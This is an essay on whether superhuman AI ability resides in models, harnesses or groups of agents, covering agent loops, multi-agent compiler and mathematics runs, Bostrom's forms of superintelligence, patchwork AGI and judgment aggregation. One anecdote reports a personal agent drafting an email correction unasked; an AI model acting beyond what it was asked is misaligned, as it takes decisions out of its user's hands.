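# Whether superintelligence exists only in groups of AI systems or inside a harness, and what follows if it does

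## What it means to say that superintelligence exists only in a group or a harness

Superintelligence is ability far above the human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which humans set the level or what sort of thing has the ability. The second question began to matter in practice in 2026, when some of the strongest results in AI came from many copies of a language model running at once, with tools, stored notes and automatic checkers. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 communicating AI agents found the company's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. One might credit such a result to the model, the software around it, or the group, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of how they work together.

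### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. For a language model, both are text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, describes the model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt, sometimes with pages of written reasoning, and then does nothing until another program calls it again.

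That other program is the harness, also called the scaffold. It gives a model its instructions, tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that runs them. Hugging Face notes that usage has not settled, and that the makers of coding products such as Claude Code and Codex use "harness" for everything except the model. That broad sense suits the question of whether an ability lies in the model or in what surrounds it.

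*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding product works. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The output is either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that prints the README file.
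3. If the output requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds both the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again with the longer text.
4. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request.

Each call starts with only the text in the prompt, so the harness stores the memory of the task. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text for one call, and a long task can fill it. When the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Other harnesses also keep notes in outside storage and add them back to the prompt when they become relevant.

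Checking and retrying build on this loop. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, describes doing this in early 2026. A short script restarted the model, Claude, each time it finished a piece of work, and test programs showed whether the new code worked. Repeated attempts help only if there is a verifier, a procedure that tells correct results from incorrect ones. The tests served as the verifier here, and most of Carlini's effort went into them and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini found that a verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the model solves the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

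An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. An AI agent is an instance that runs in a harness and pursues a task over many steps. Developers shorten this to "Agent = Model + Harness", a formula that Hugging Face repeats.

### How many agents become a collective

A collective is several AI agents, sometimes with people among them, whose work is combined. Often an orchestrator, which is a program or an agent, divides the work and puts the results together. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one agent leads a team. The lead starts the other agents, each a separate instance with its own context window, and writes a shared list of tasks. Each task is marked pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task that depends on an unfinished one. An agent that finishes its task takes the next free one,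 and a file lock prevents two agents from taking the same task. The software delivers messages by writing them to the recipient's mailbox file. At the end, the lead combines the findings. A team uses far more text than a single session, and Anthropic recommends a single session, or helpers that only report back to it, for work that must be done in sequence or that touches the same file.

A group of agents can work without an orchestrator. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, coordinating only through a shared code repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the storage system forced the second to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among them. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which amounts to one giant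 task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by changing the harness, keeping the same model and number of agents. The new harness built most of the kernel with GCC, a standard compiler already known to work, and used the agents' compiler only on a random selection of files, so that each agent had different files and different bugs to work on.

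It isn't always clear where one agent's harness ends and a collective begins. An agent can call a sub-agent, which has its own model and instructions, and receive a result without information about how the sub-agent produced it. For the calling agent, this is much like using a tool. Hugging Face notes that software frameworks draw the line between a tool and a sub-agent in different places. Any arrangement of models, harness, tools and people can be called a "composite system", whether or not the whole is a *group agent*, which has something like beliefs and goals of its own.

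### Two claims, each with a weak and a strong reading

The harness claim is that a model is superhuman only when it runs inside a suitable harness. The aggregate claim is that superhuman ability belongs only to a collective and to none of its members. If one agent with a proof checker, working alone for a month, outdid every living mathematician, that would fit the harness claim for mathematics but contradict the aggregate claim. It is harder to construct a case that fits only the aggregate claim, because agents can combine their work only through shared files, messages or a person who carries results between them, and all of these are outside the model.

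The harness claim also has a trivially true version. A bare model produces one output and stops, so any job that takes weeks of acting and observing needs some harness. People can still disagree about whether a plain loop with a few general tools is enough, or whether the ability depends on checks, memory and a division of labour that engineers designed for the task.

Each claim has a weak reading, that superhuman ability appears *first* in a harness or a group, and a strong reading, that it can exist *only* there. Suppose 10,000 agents do something this year that no single agent can do, and two years later a newer model does it in one call. For that ability, the weak claim about groups would be true and the strong one false. Dated results can test the weak reading directly, since it is about the order of events. No number of successful group runs can establish the strong reading, because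 they show only that a group is enough, not that one is necessary. Its defenders need to argue that single systems have some limit that better training and faster hardware would not remove.

If the strong aggregate claim were true, a cap on how many agents may work together would also cap what AI can do, but if only the weak one is true, the cap just delays superintelligence.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

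The philosopher Nick Bostrom has treated groups differently over the years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A network of computers could qualify, but companies and the scientific community could not, because they do worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community) and because "they are not intellects". The general definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, keeps the word "intellect" and, like the earlier one, leaves open how a superintelligence is built.

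The 2014 book then divides superintelligence into three forms. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry with page references to the book, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the second form as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the third as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to the collective form, but that Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than today's human groups. A large firm therefore still doesn't qualify, but the reason is now its level of performance rather than its being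 a group.

Bostrom can recognize a collective form of superintelligence without accepting the aggregate claim. Each form has its own "direct reach", the tasks it is especially good at, and the collective form is best at work that splits into parallel parts. But any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so in Bostrom's view their "indirect reach" is the same. For example, a collective of AI researchers might build a single mind that has quality superintelligence.

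*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, makes a further argument that directly opposes the strong aggregate claim. It argues that a comparably fast single mind should be able to do whatever a collective does, at least as well, because a collective needs a task that splits into parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any one part as quickly. Groups do bring together different knowledge and approaches, but the guide argues that one fast system could also take varied approaches at different times.

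This seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't refute the weak claim. Anyone with enough money and machines can start 10,000 copies, but nobody can make one instance run 10,000 times faster on request. Also, a fast system that worked through thousands of approaches in turn, with separate notes for each, would look a lot like a collective whose members take turns.

A harness does not clearly fit any of the three forms. Adding a proof checker to one agent does not add another member, make the agent faster, or change the model. Yet the combined system now produces proofs that people can rely on, and judged by its results, it might appear to be of higher quality.

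### A bar set above large organisations

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026, since revised), defines two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as intelligent as one human, specified as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, so systems that excel in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not count. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of ideal size.

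They set a rough threshold for ASI. It would at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, comparable to an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010, and it would finish in a year or less. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as better tools make humans more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI on any task by first building one and then using it.

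The bar is so high partly because it is hard to decide whether an AI system is an individual or a collective. The team point out that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. If the bar were the level of one expert, someone would have to decide whether those instances count as one competitor or many. That decision hardly matters when the bar is above whole research fields, because a system that clears it is superhuman by any ordinary comparison, however many parts it has.

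This definition is convenient, but it doesn't settle the aggregate claim. A collective could meet it while each member stays at the human level, and Genewein and colleagues expect that this may happen. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to ASI. (In a related idea, patchwork AGI, general intelligence itself arises from a network of agents that individually lack it.) But they also describe larger models and new kinds of algorithm as routes to ASI, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

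The team considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This test is even stricter, perhaps much stricter, because people may be able to add something to AI systems far into the superhuman range.

The top level in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) likewise requires a system to beat groups of human experts, but the system and the experts must work under the same infrastructure and price limits. For each family of tasks, the margin is $m = (q_A - q_H)/\sigma_\Delta$, where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's and the experts' work and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference. The system wins a family if $m$ reaches a threshold such as 2, and it must win every family. A system that needs very expensive computing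 to beat the experts could pass the Google DeepMind test and fail this one. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks in a family grows, so a small but steady lead over many tasks can pass as easily as a huge lead over a few. Reaching the threshold therefore shows that the system is better than the experts, but not that it is *far* better, as "super" normally implies.

### How the choice of opponent decides the answer

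Carlini's 16 agents are a good example because their one product supports several comparisons. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families.

Compared with a single excellent programmer who starts from an empty file, the system is superhuman in speed and cost but not in quality. The agents averaged more than 7,000 lines a day, which nobody writes by hand, and Carlini says the work cost a fraction of what it would have cost Carlini alone, let alone a team. But Carlini judges the code to be nowhere near what an expert in the language might produce.

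If the programmer is allowed tools and needs a working compiler, they can install GCC, which produces more efficient code with every optimisation switched off than the agents' compiler does with every optimisation switched on. The programmer could also use AI agents, but then the comparison would no longer be between a human expert and AI agents, because both sides would have both. Carlini can fairly be described as an expert with AI agents, since he wrote the loop and the tests and found the way past the kernel problem.

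If the opponent is a large organisation, the natural choice is the community that has developed GCC over decades. GCC is plainly better than the agents' compiler, which had no dependable assembler or linker (the programs that finish a compiler's work) and used GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The GCC community had far more time, though, and a verdict depends on whether that counts. Under the Google DeepMind rule, it would count only up to a point, ten years for the humans against one for the machine. These comparisons show that the same system can be superhuman or not, depending on who the opponent is and what they may use. They don't measure what AI can do at the end of 2026, because the model dates from the start of the year and the task covers only one area of programming.

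Humans rarely compete without tools either. A mathematician works with paper, a library, a computer and colleagues, and still gets the credit for the theorem. Anyone who says that a model with a proof checker is not itself superhuman, because the checker did part of the work, should apply the same reasoning to the mathematician. A bare model answering one prompt is like a person taking a closed-book exam with nobody to ask. Models do rather well under those conditions. Genewein and colleagues regard current ones as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count even as AGI.

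## Arguments that superhuman ability will be collective, and the replies

Long before anyone could run thousands of agents at once, people were arguing that machine intelligence would take the form of a group. Some of their arguments are based on how minds work, and others on firms and sciences, the history of intelligence on Earth, or the market for AI. Each might support the strong aggregate claim, that superhuman ability can exist only in a group, or just the weak claim, that a group will reach superhuman ability first.

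### Minds made of mindless parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is a large collection of small processes, none of them intelligent. He called these processes agents, though they are far simpler than AI agents. In one of the book's examples, a child builds a tower of toy blocks. A process named Builder only switches on other processes, which start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The process that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches, none of which knows how.

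Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that human intelligence comes from many unintelligent parts working together, other intelligence works the same way, and so a superintelligence will also be a society. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about the parts inside a mind. The child still counts as one builder, whatever goes on in the child's head. If Minsky's processes counted as members of a group, every human would be a collective, and so would a single model with its billions of adjustable numbers. The aggregate claim would then be true of any intelligent system and would give no reason to expect more from 10,000 agents than from one.

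Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses*, an essay on the agent economy, extends Minsky's idea to groups of AI systems. If parts produce intelligence within a model, and models produce more of it within a larger system, then many such systems that check and build on each other's work should produce still more. I doubt that this holds in general. Minsky's parts gain so much by combining because each can do almost nothing alone, whereas an AI agent can already do much of a job alone. How much a group adds depends on what each agent lacks. The essay also lists ways groups lose intelligence, such as free-riding and information cascades, in which people copy others' choices against their own judgement.

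### Firms and sciences as superhuman groups

A large manufacturer can design and build an airliner, but no one who works there could do it alone, so the ability seems to belong to the firm. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, say much the same of research institutes, which solve problems across disciplines that no polymath could. They also point to financial markets, where prices combine the information and decisions of many traders. *Faster Horses* traces the idea back to Aristotle's *Politics*, which compares the judgement of a crowd to a dinner that many people contribute to, which is better than one paid for by a single host. If groups like these count, superhuman collectives have existed for centuries.

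This argument is hard to fault as proof that a group can do what none of its members can. Bostrom's early objection, that such groups do worse than one brain at many tasks, only shows that they are not superhuman at everything. But the argument doesn't show that an individual could never do the same, since people need firms largely because of human limitations. A person takes decades to master one field, talks slowly and sleeps, whereas a model learns from the texts of many fields during one training run, and its developers can make the next model bigger.

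A large membership doesn't guarantee anything either, so the argument from firms is really about organisation. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) that a firm that gives each of its 10,000 employees a powerful AI ends up with 10,000 separate accounts and gains nothing as an organisation. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg likewise argue that tests of individual AI systems miss thresholds of coordination, which matter more to the economy than skills alone.

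A 1999 chess game shows how well a large group can do against one very strong player. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part over four months, and the team played whichever move won the most votes. Four young experts recommended moves, and participants analysed positions together in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

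The team played far above the level of its typical member, and Kasparov said that no other game had taken him as much effort. Still, tens of thousands of weaker players did not beat one stronger player. Chess suits a crowd badly because each move depends on the whole position, so players can't divide a move among themselves. A vote can select one member's good idea if enough voters recognise it, but voting doesn't improve the idea. Perhaps the team would have won with a better system than voting, in which case organisation is again what matters.

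Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, is a bigger problem for the strong claim. It beat Kasparov in a match two years before that game, so superhuman ability in at least one narrow field did not require a group.

### The history of intelligence as a history of groups

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay that also appeared in the journal *Science*, argue from earlier leaps in intelligence:

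1. Each earlier leap came from a new kind of social group, and not from an upgrade to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved it into institutions that outlast their members.
2. AI continues this series, because language models learn from the record of human communication.
3. So the next leap will also come from a new kind of group, in which billions of people interact with even more AI agents.

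They conclude that the usual picture, in which a single mind improves itself to godlike intelligence, is "almost certainly wrong". One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. In that sense, the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

This comes closer to the strong claim than Minsky or the argument from firms does. But it generalizes from a handful of cases, and they support it less clearly than they seem to. The point about primates comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links the size of a species' groups to the size of each animal's neocortex. On that account, individual brains improved along with the groups. Language also needed brains that could learn it, and chimpanzees would not have invented bookkeeping in a group of any size.

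The earlier leaps may also have taken a social form for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution takes a very long time to enlarge a brain, while a practice such as writing can spread in a few generations, so humans could gain ability faster as a group. AI developers can both start more copies today and train a larger model over some months, and nothing in the history of primates or Sumer shows which will increase ability more.

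Evans and colleagues also have evidence from within single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out long reasoning before they answer. In earlier work, Evans and others found that this reasoning often reads like a conversation among several points of view, which question, check and reconcile each other's ideas. They call it a "society of thought". When they prompted and strengthened the conversation, the results indicated that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes such conversation more common, even though the models aren't told to produce it.

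The essay treats this as a sign that good reasoning is social even within one mind. That may be so, but the finding is awkward for the aggregate claim, because the whole debate takes place in the output of one instance. Either a lone model can contain the society it needs, or it reasons well without one, depending on whether the debate counts as a society.

In a friendly but sceptical reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) points out that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, and that the public debate about AI supplies examples daily. Science yields less and less for the effort that goes into it, which Holme takes as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. In Holme's alternative history, a surplus of collective intelligence may have carried humanity to its present knowledge, which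 people then fed into AI, but from here on intelligence and stupidity may cancel out, so that neither people nor groups of agents get much further.

Holme offers this only as a story that nobody could yet rule out. Evidence from mathematics counted against it six months later, when OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how many agents believe it. Holme's worry may well still apply to groups that forecast elections or write policy, which have nothing comparable to stop a shared mistake.

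I think the most useful part of Holme's reply is the advice to stop arguing from human society altogether, though Holme admits to having just argued that way. The advice also applies to the point about science. Research may yield less because easy discoveries run out or because researchers get in each other's way, and only the second is a fault of groups. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* separates these two causes. Conventional models of research include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but they assume that society can use any amount of research effort at once. How quickly technology improves society's ability to do so is a separate unknown, and the rate for AI agents may differ from the human record.

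### Services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reached a collective picture by another route. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, a future in which advanced AI consists of many systems that each do a limited job. The core of the argument goes like this:

1. Developing AI consists of tasks, such as preparing data, designing systems and testing them, and AI can take over each of these.
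2. Once it has, people can get a new AI system for almost any task on request.
3. A set of services that includes the making of new services is as general in its abilities as any single agent.
4. Superintelligent ability can therefore arrive without a superintelligent agent.

The services model predicts what is likely and what is needed for superhuman capability. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinated, limited services than from one monolithic agent. Drexler did not hold that a single superintelligent agent was impossible, and the comparison in step 3 would make little sense if it were. The model therefore supports something like the claim that superintelligence will come first from groups of services, and perhaps that such groups are sufficient, but not that it can exist only in groups.

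The writer Gwern Branwen had already published the best-known argument against a world of mere tools, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), in response to an older proposal to build AI that only advises and leaves all action to people. Part of the argument is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a firm that lets its AI act directly will be faster and will win business from a firm that doesn't. The other part is about intelligence. A system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when it has thought enough. These choices make it better even at the problems a tool is supposed to solve, so a developer who only wants the best tool still has a reason to build an agent.

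Gwern has turned out to be right about the market. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the most popular program in Apple's App Store was Muse, a personal agent from Meta that acts on its user's accounts. One of Mollick's own agents noticed a wrong project number in an email to the town about a permit and drafted a correction without being asked.

But this argument defeats only part of Drexler's model. Gwern shows why the parts of an AI system tend to become agents, not whether there will be one agent or many. An agent in this sense can still be one of 10,000, with a limited job that ends when it hands over a result. Drexler's emphasis on separate, specialised modules has held up less well, since the agents in today's groups are often copies of one general model. In Carlini's compiler project, for instance, the same model did all the jobs, and the agents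 differed only in their instructions and current tasks.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues adapt the idea to a world of language-model agents. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis holds that general intelligence may initially emerge from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They use it mainly to argue for safety measures that cover networks as well as single systems. The hypothesis builds up in steps:

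1. AI skills are uneven. A model can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, so no single agent covers everything people can do.
2. The best models cost too much for most tasks. Businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and this demand creates many different agents.
3. These agents specialise. A harness for one field contains knowledge of that field and may make the agent worse at other work, so different agents end up with complementary skills.
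4. Shared protocols let agents find and use each other's skills. Two examples are the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which are common standards for connecting agents to tools and to other agents.
5. An orchestrator sends each task to the agents and tools that suit it. General intelligence could then appear gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might even appear without one, if agents borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

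Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A has agent B search for news and filings, agent C extract the revenue and income figures, and agent D analyse the trend by running code. A then writes the summary. They say that the group can produce a financial analysis and that none of the four agents can do so alone. But B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and one harness could give all of these to a single agent, so the example shows the need for a harness rather than a group.

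The premise about uneven skills will also soon be out of date. Most models in the paper have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR, the evaluation group behind this measure, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Models still have gaps in their skills, but the case for a patchwork weakens as those gaps close.

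Cost is a stronger premise. Even if one model could do everything, a firm would still give simple work to a cheap agent. But this argument assumes that the expensive model could do the work too. Tomašev and colleagues write that it would be wasteful to use "a single hyperintelligent agent" where a cheaper specialist exists, while a defender of the strong claim would have to say that a single hyperintelligent agent can't exist.

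The orchestrator in such a network has to break up an unfamiliar problem, know which agent can handle each part, and notice when a result is wrong. A system that can do this for any problem has a good part of what people mean by general intelligence, so the network may have a nearly general member after all. One can reply, correctly, that managers direct specialists whose work they could not do themselves, but managers who cannot judge the work at all tend to do badly. A network without an orchestrator avoids this objection only if its ordinary agents are good at judging one another.

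Tomašev and colleagues allow that human experts may supply skills the agents lack. They count the result as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents still set the goals and coordinate the work. Without a condition like this, the idea becomes trivial, because a network that can hand any hard task to a person can do whatever people can.

All of this is about reaching the human level, and a superhuman patchwork needs a further premise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they are connected, as far as computing power allows. Digital agents can exchange information very quickly, and a coordinator can deal with each of them directly, without layers of management. Copies of one model may also be less likely to pursue conflicting aims, but they are also less likely to have the complementary skills that the hypothesis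 started from. They can still differ in their tools, notes and approaches, though how much those differences help is an open question.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents increases speed more than intelligence. On harder problems, the gains from extra agents often shrink very fast and may stop altogether. Naam concedes that the data are limited and that the pattern may change. If the pattern holds, though, better models would bring superhuman ability sooner than more copies would, which counts against both the weak claim and the strong one.

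### Whether training absorbs the harness

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) combine the aggregate claim with the harness claim. They argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. In lines quoted by Neely (2026) in *Agent networks*, they write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it consists of several models, stores of memory and tools that come together only for a time. They argue that the intelligence of a network will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", and that a harness that coordinates several models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026) made a popular version of the argument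 in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, published in *Time* that autumn, where he wrote that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together.

The inference seems to be that if a good arrangement of weaker models beats a stronger model, the ability belongs to the arrangement. This comparison is unfair, since anyone can put the stronger model in a harness too. Bratton and colleagues also hold that performance does not depend directly on who or what fills a role. Evans and colleagues similarly say that courtrooms function because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. Courtrooms do function that way, but the same court reaches better judgments with a better judge.

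A more general reply is that training teaches models to do what harnesses do for them. People who make this reply usually cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton's argument, as O'Reilly (2026) summarises it in *Human-Pilled*, is that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that scale with computation have beaten methods built on human expertise by a large margin. A harness contains a lot of human expertise about how to plan, what to look up and how to divide work. If models learn to do these things themselves, each new generation needs less of that expertise in its harness.

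Mollick applies the lesson to how agents are organised. Until 2026 he expected that groups of agents would need careful design, rather like a company, and that people would take a long time to work it out. But models had already taken over other work that the harness used to do. They learned to look for information that developers had built elaborate systems to feed them, and newer models planned tasks better than the step-by-step templates people had written. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, Mollick notes, the company set the goals but provided little structure beyond a few groups, one change of direction, and Codex to carry the best ideas between groups. The agents arranged the rest themselves, sending each other about 2.7 million messages. On a much smaller scale, when Mollick asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for a blog post, it started three agents, or thirteen when he added a few sentences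 about which teams to form.

Some comparisons of coding agents fit this view. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) finds that the strongest models lose little when they move from their makers' harness to a generic one, while some weaker ones lose almost ten percentage points. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes a small experiment by Naresh Jain in which a frontier model passed all ten attempts with or without an elaborate harness, while a cheaper model passed three without it and ten with it.

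I find this persuasive against the idea that superhuman ability depends on harnesses that engineers design for each kind of task. It is a much weaker objection to the aggregate claim, because Mollick's main example is itself a group of 10,000 agents. Starting more agents is also a way to use more computation, and Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that scale. On this reading, the bitter lesson favours large groups with little structure. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) similarly forecast that models trained to cooperate will replace arrangements that depend on clever prompts, and that systems of many agents will be almost everywhere.

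Absorption counts against groups only if a single model can take over the whole group's work. *The Illusion of the Swarm* argues that in many commercial systems where every agent runs the same model, using multiple agents is a temporary way around limits in routing and coordination, and that developers can sometimes merge the system back into one model. This is plausible for four agents that pass a document along, but less so for agents that try thousands of approaches at the same time, because the gain comes from doing the work in parallel.

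Training also cannot replace everything outside the model, and to that extent the harness claim is trivially true. Training may reduce the mistakes in a model's proofs, but a mathematician who doesn't trust the model still wants a separate program to check them. Even if a model can identify which experiment to run, running it still requires a laboratory.

### What argument alone can settle

None of these writers names a limit that would permanently keep every individual system below the superhuman level. Tomašev and colleagues mention short context windows, specialised training data and restricted access to tools, but developers can relax all of these. A better candidate is the time signals take to travel. Because of this delay, a large enough computer must consist of parts that act on slightly old information about each other, and no training changes that. Such a machine would not necessarily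 be a group, though. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips that worked in parallel, but hardly anyone calls it a group, because the chips all served a single search.

So the strong claim depends partly on what counts as a group. If parallel chips, Minsky's processes and a conversation within one model's output all count, the claim holds, but only because nothing could contradict it. If a group requires separate agents with their own contexts, the claim is definite, but the arguments above do not establish it.

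None of the replies refutes the weak claim, but reasoning can't confirm it either. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four pathways to superintelligence, alongside larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. Someone who accepts all four can still think coordination is likely to get there first. Whether it is depends on how many copies of a weaker model it takes to match one copy of a stronger model at a given task, and on how quickly that number changes as models improve. We can't work out either quantity from analogies with firms, primates or minds.

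## When a group of AI systems counts as one agent

So far, "agent" has meant one instance in a harness that pursues a task. A group of such agents may also be an agent, but whether it is one is a separate question from how much it can do. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the best-known account of when a group qualifies. On their account, a group is an agent in its own right if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on its goals in line with its beliefs. Its members don't have to share those beliefs or goals.

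### Why a group can't simply vote on its beliefs

An agent's beliefs must be at least roughly consistent, or nobody could use them to predict what it will do. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed how hard consistency is for a group to achieve. One of its examples, which legal scholars had discussed earlier, is a three-judge court deciding a contract case. Let P stand for "there was a valid contract" and Q for "the defendant broke it". The defendant is liable only if both are true.

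| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Second judge | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Third judge | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Court, by majority | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 | rejects, 2 to 1 |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it accepts P, accepts Q, and denies that both are true, a result known as the discursive dilemma. In a more extreme example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group reasons from its majority views, it concludes that they should give up the pay rise, which none of them accepts.

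This problem arises only for some sets of questions. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) explains that majority voting can produce contradictions once the questions include three or more statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. Contradictions can therefore arise when agents vote on a plan whose steps depend on each other, but not when they vote only on whether a program runs.

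List and Pettit proved that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered any rule that turns the members' views into group views, and set three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold a view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

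No rule that meets all three can guarantee that the group's views are complete (it has a verdict on every question), consistent (it never contradicts itself) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

The table contains a short proof for three voters. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many voters support it. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them also leads to one, because completeness then requires the group to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q". The proof extends to any larger odd number of voters if we add them in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither. With an even number of voters, an equal split over P is enough to prove the result, because P and "not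 P" then have the same support.

### How groups get around the theorem

A group can still reach coherent views by giving up one of the requirements. The first option is to give up universal domain and rely on the members having similar enough views. Suppose the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every statement, supporters are at one end and opponents at the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then yields the views of the middle member, which are consistent. Copies of one model that have read the same files may often come close to this, though copies with different notes may not.

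A group that gives up anonymity can let one member decide. Company directors often have this role, and an orchestrator has it in many groups of AI agents. A group can also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deriving everything else from them. The employees would then buy the safety device even though they all oppose it. For this to work, members must agree on which statements are the premises, and people often disagree about that.

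The remaining practical option is to leave some questions open. If a group votes on $k$ questions and accepts a statement only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it, its views will never contradict each other. For three questions, that means more than two thirds. But List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement will often get nothing done.

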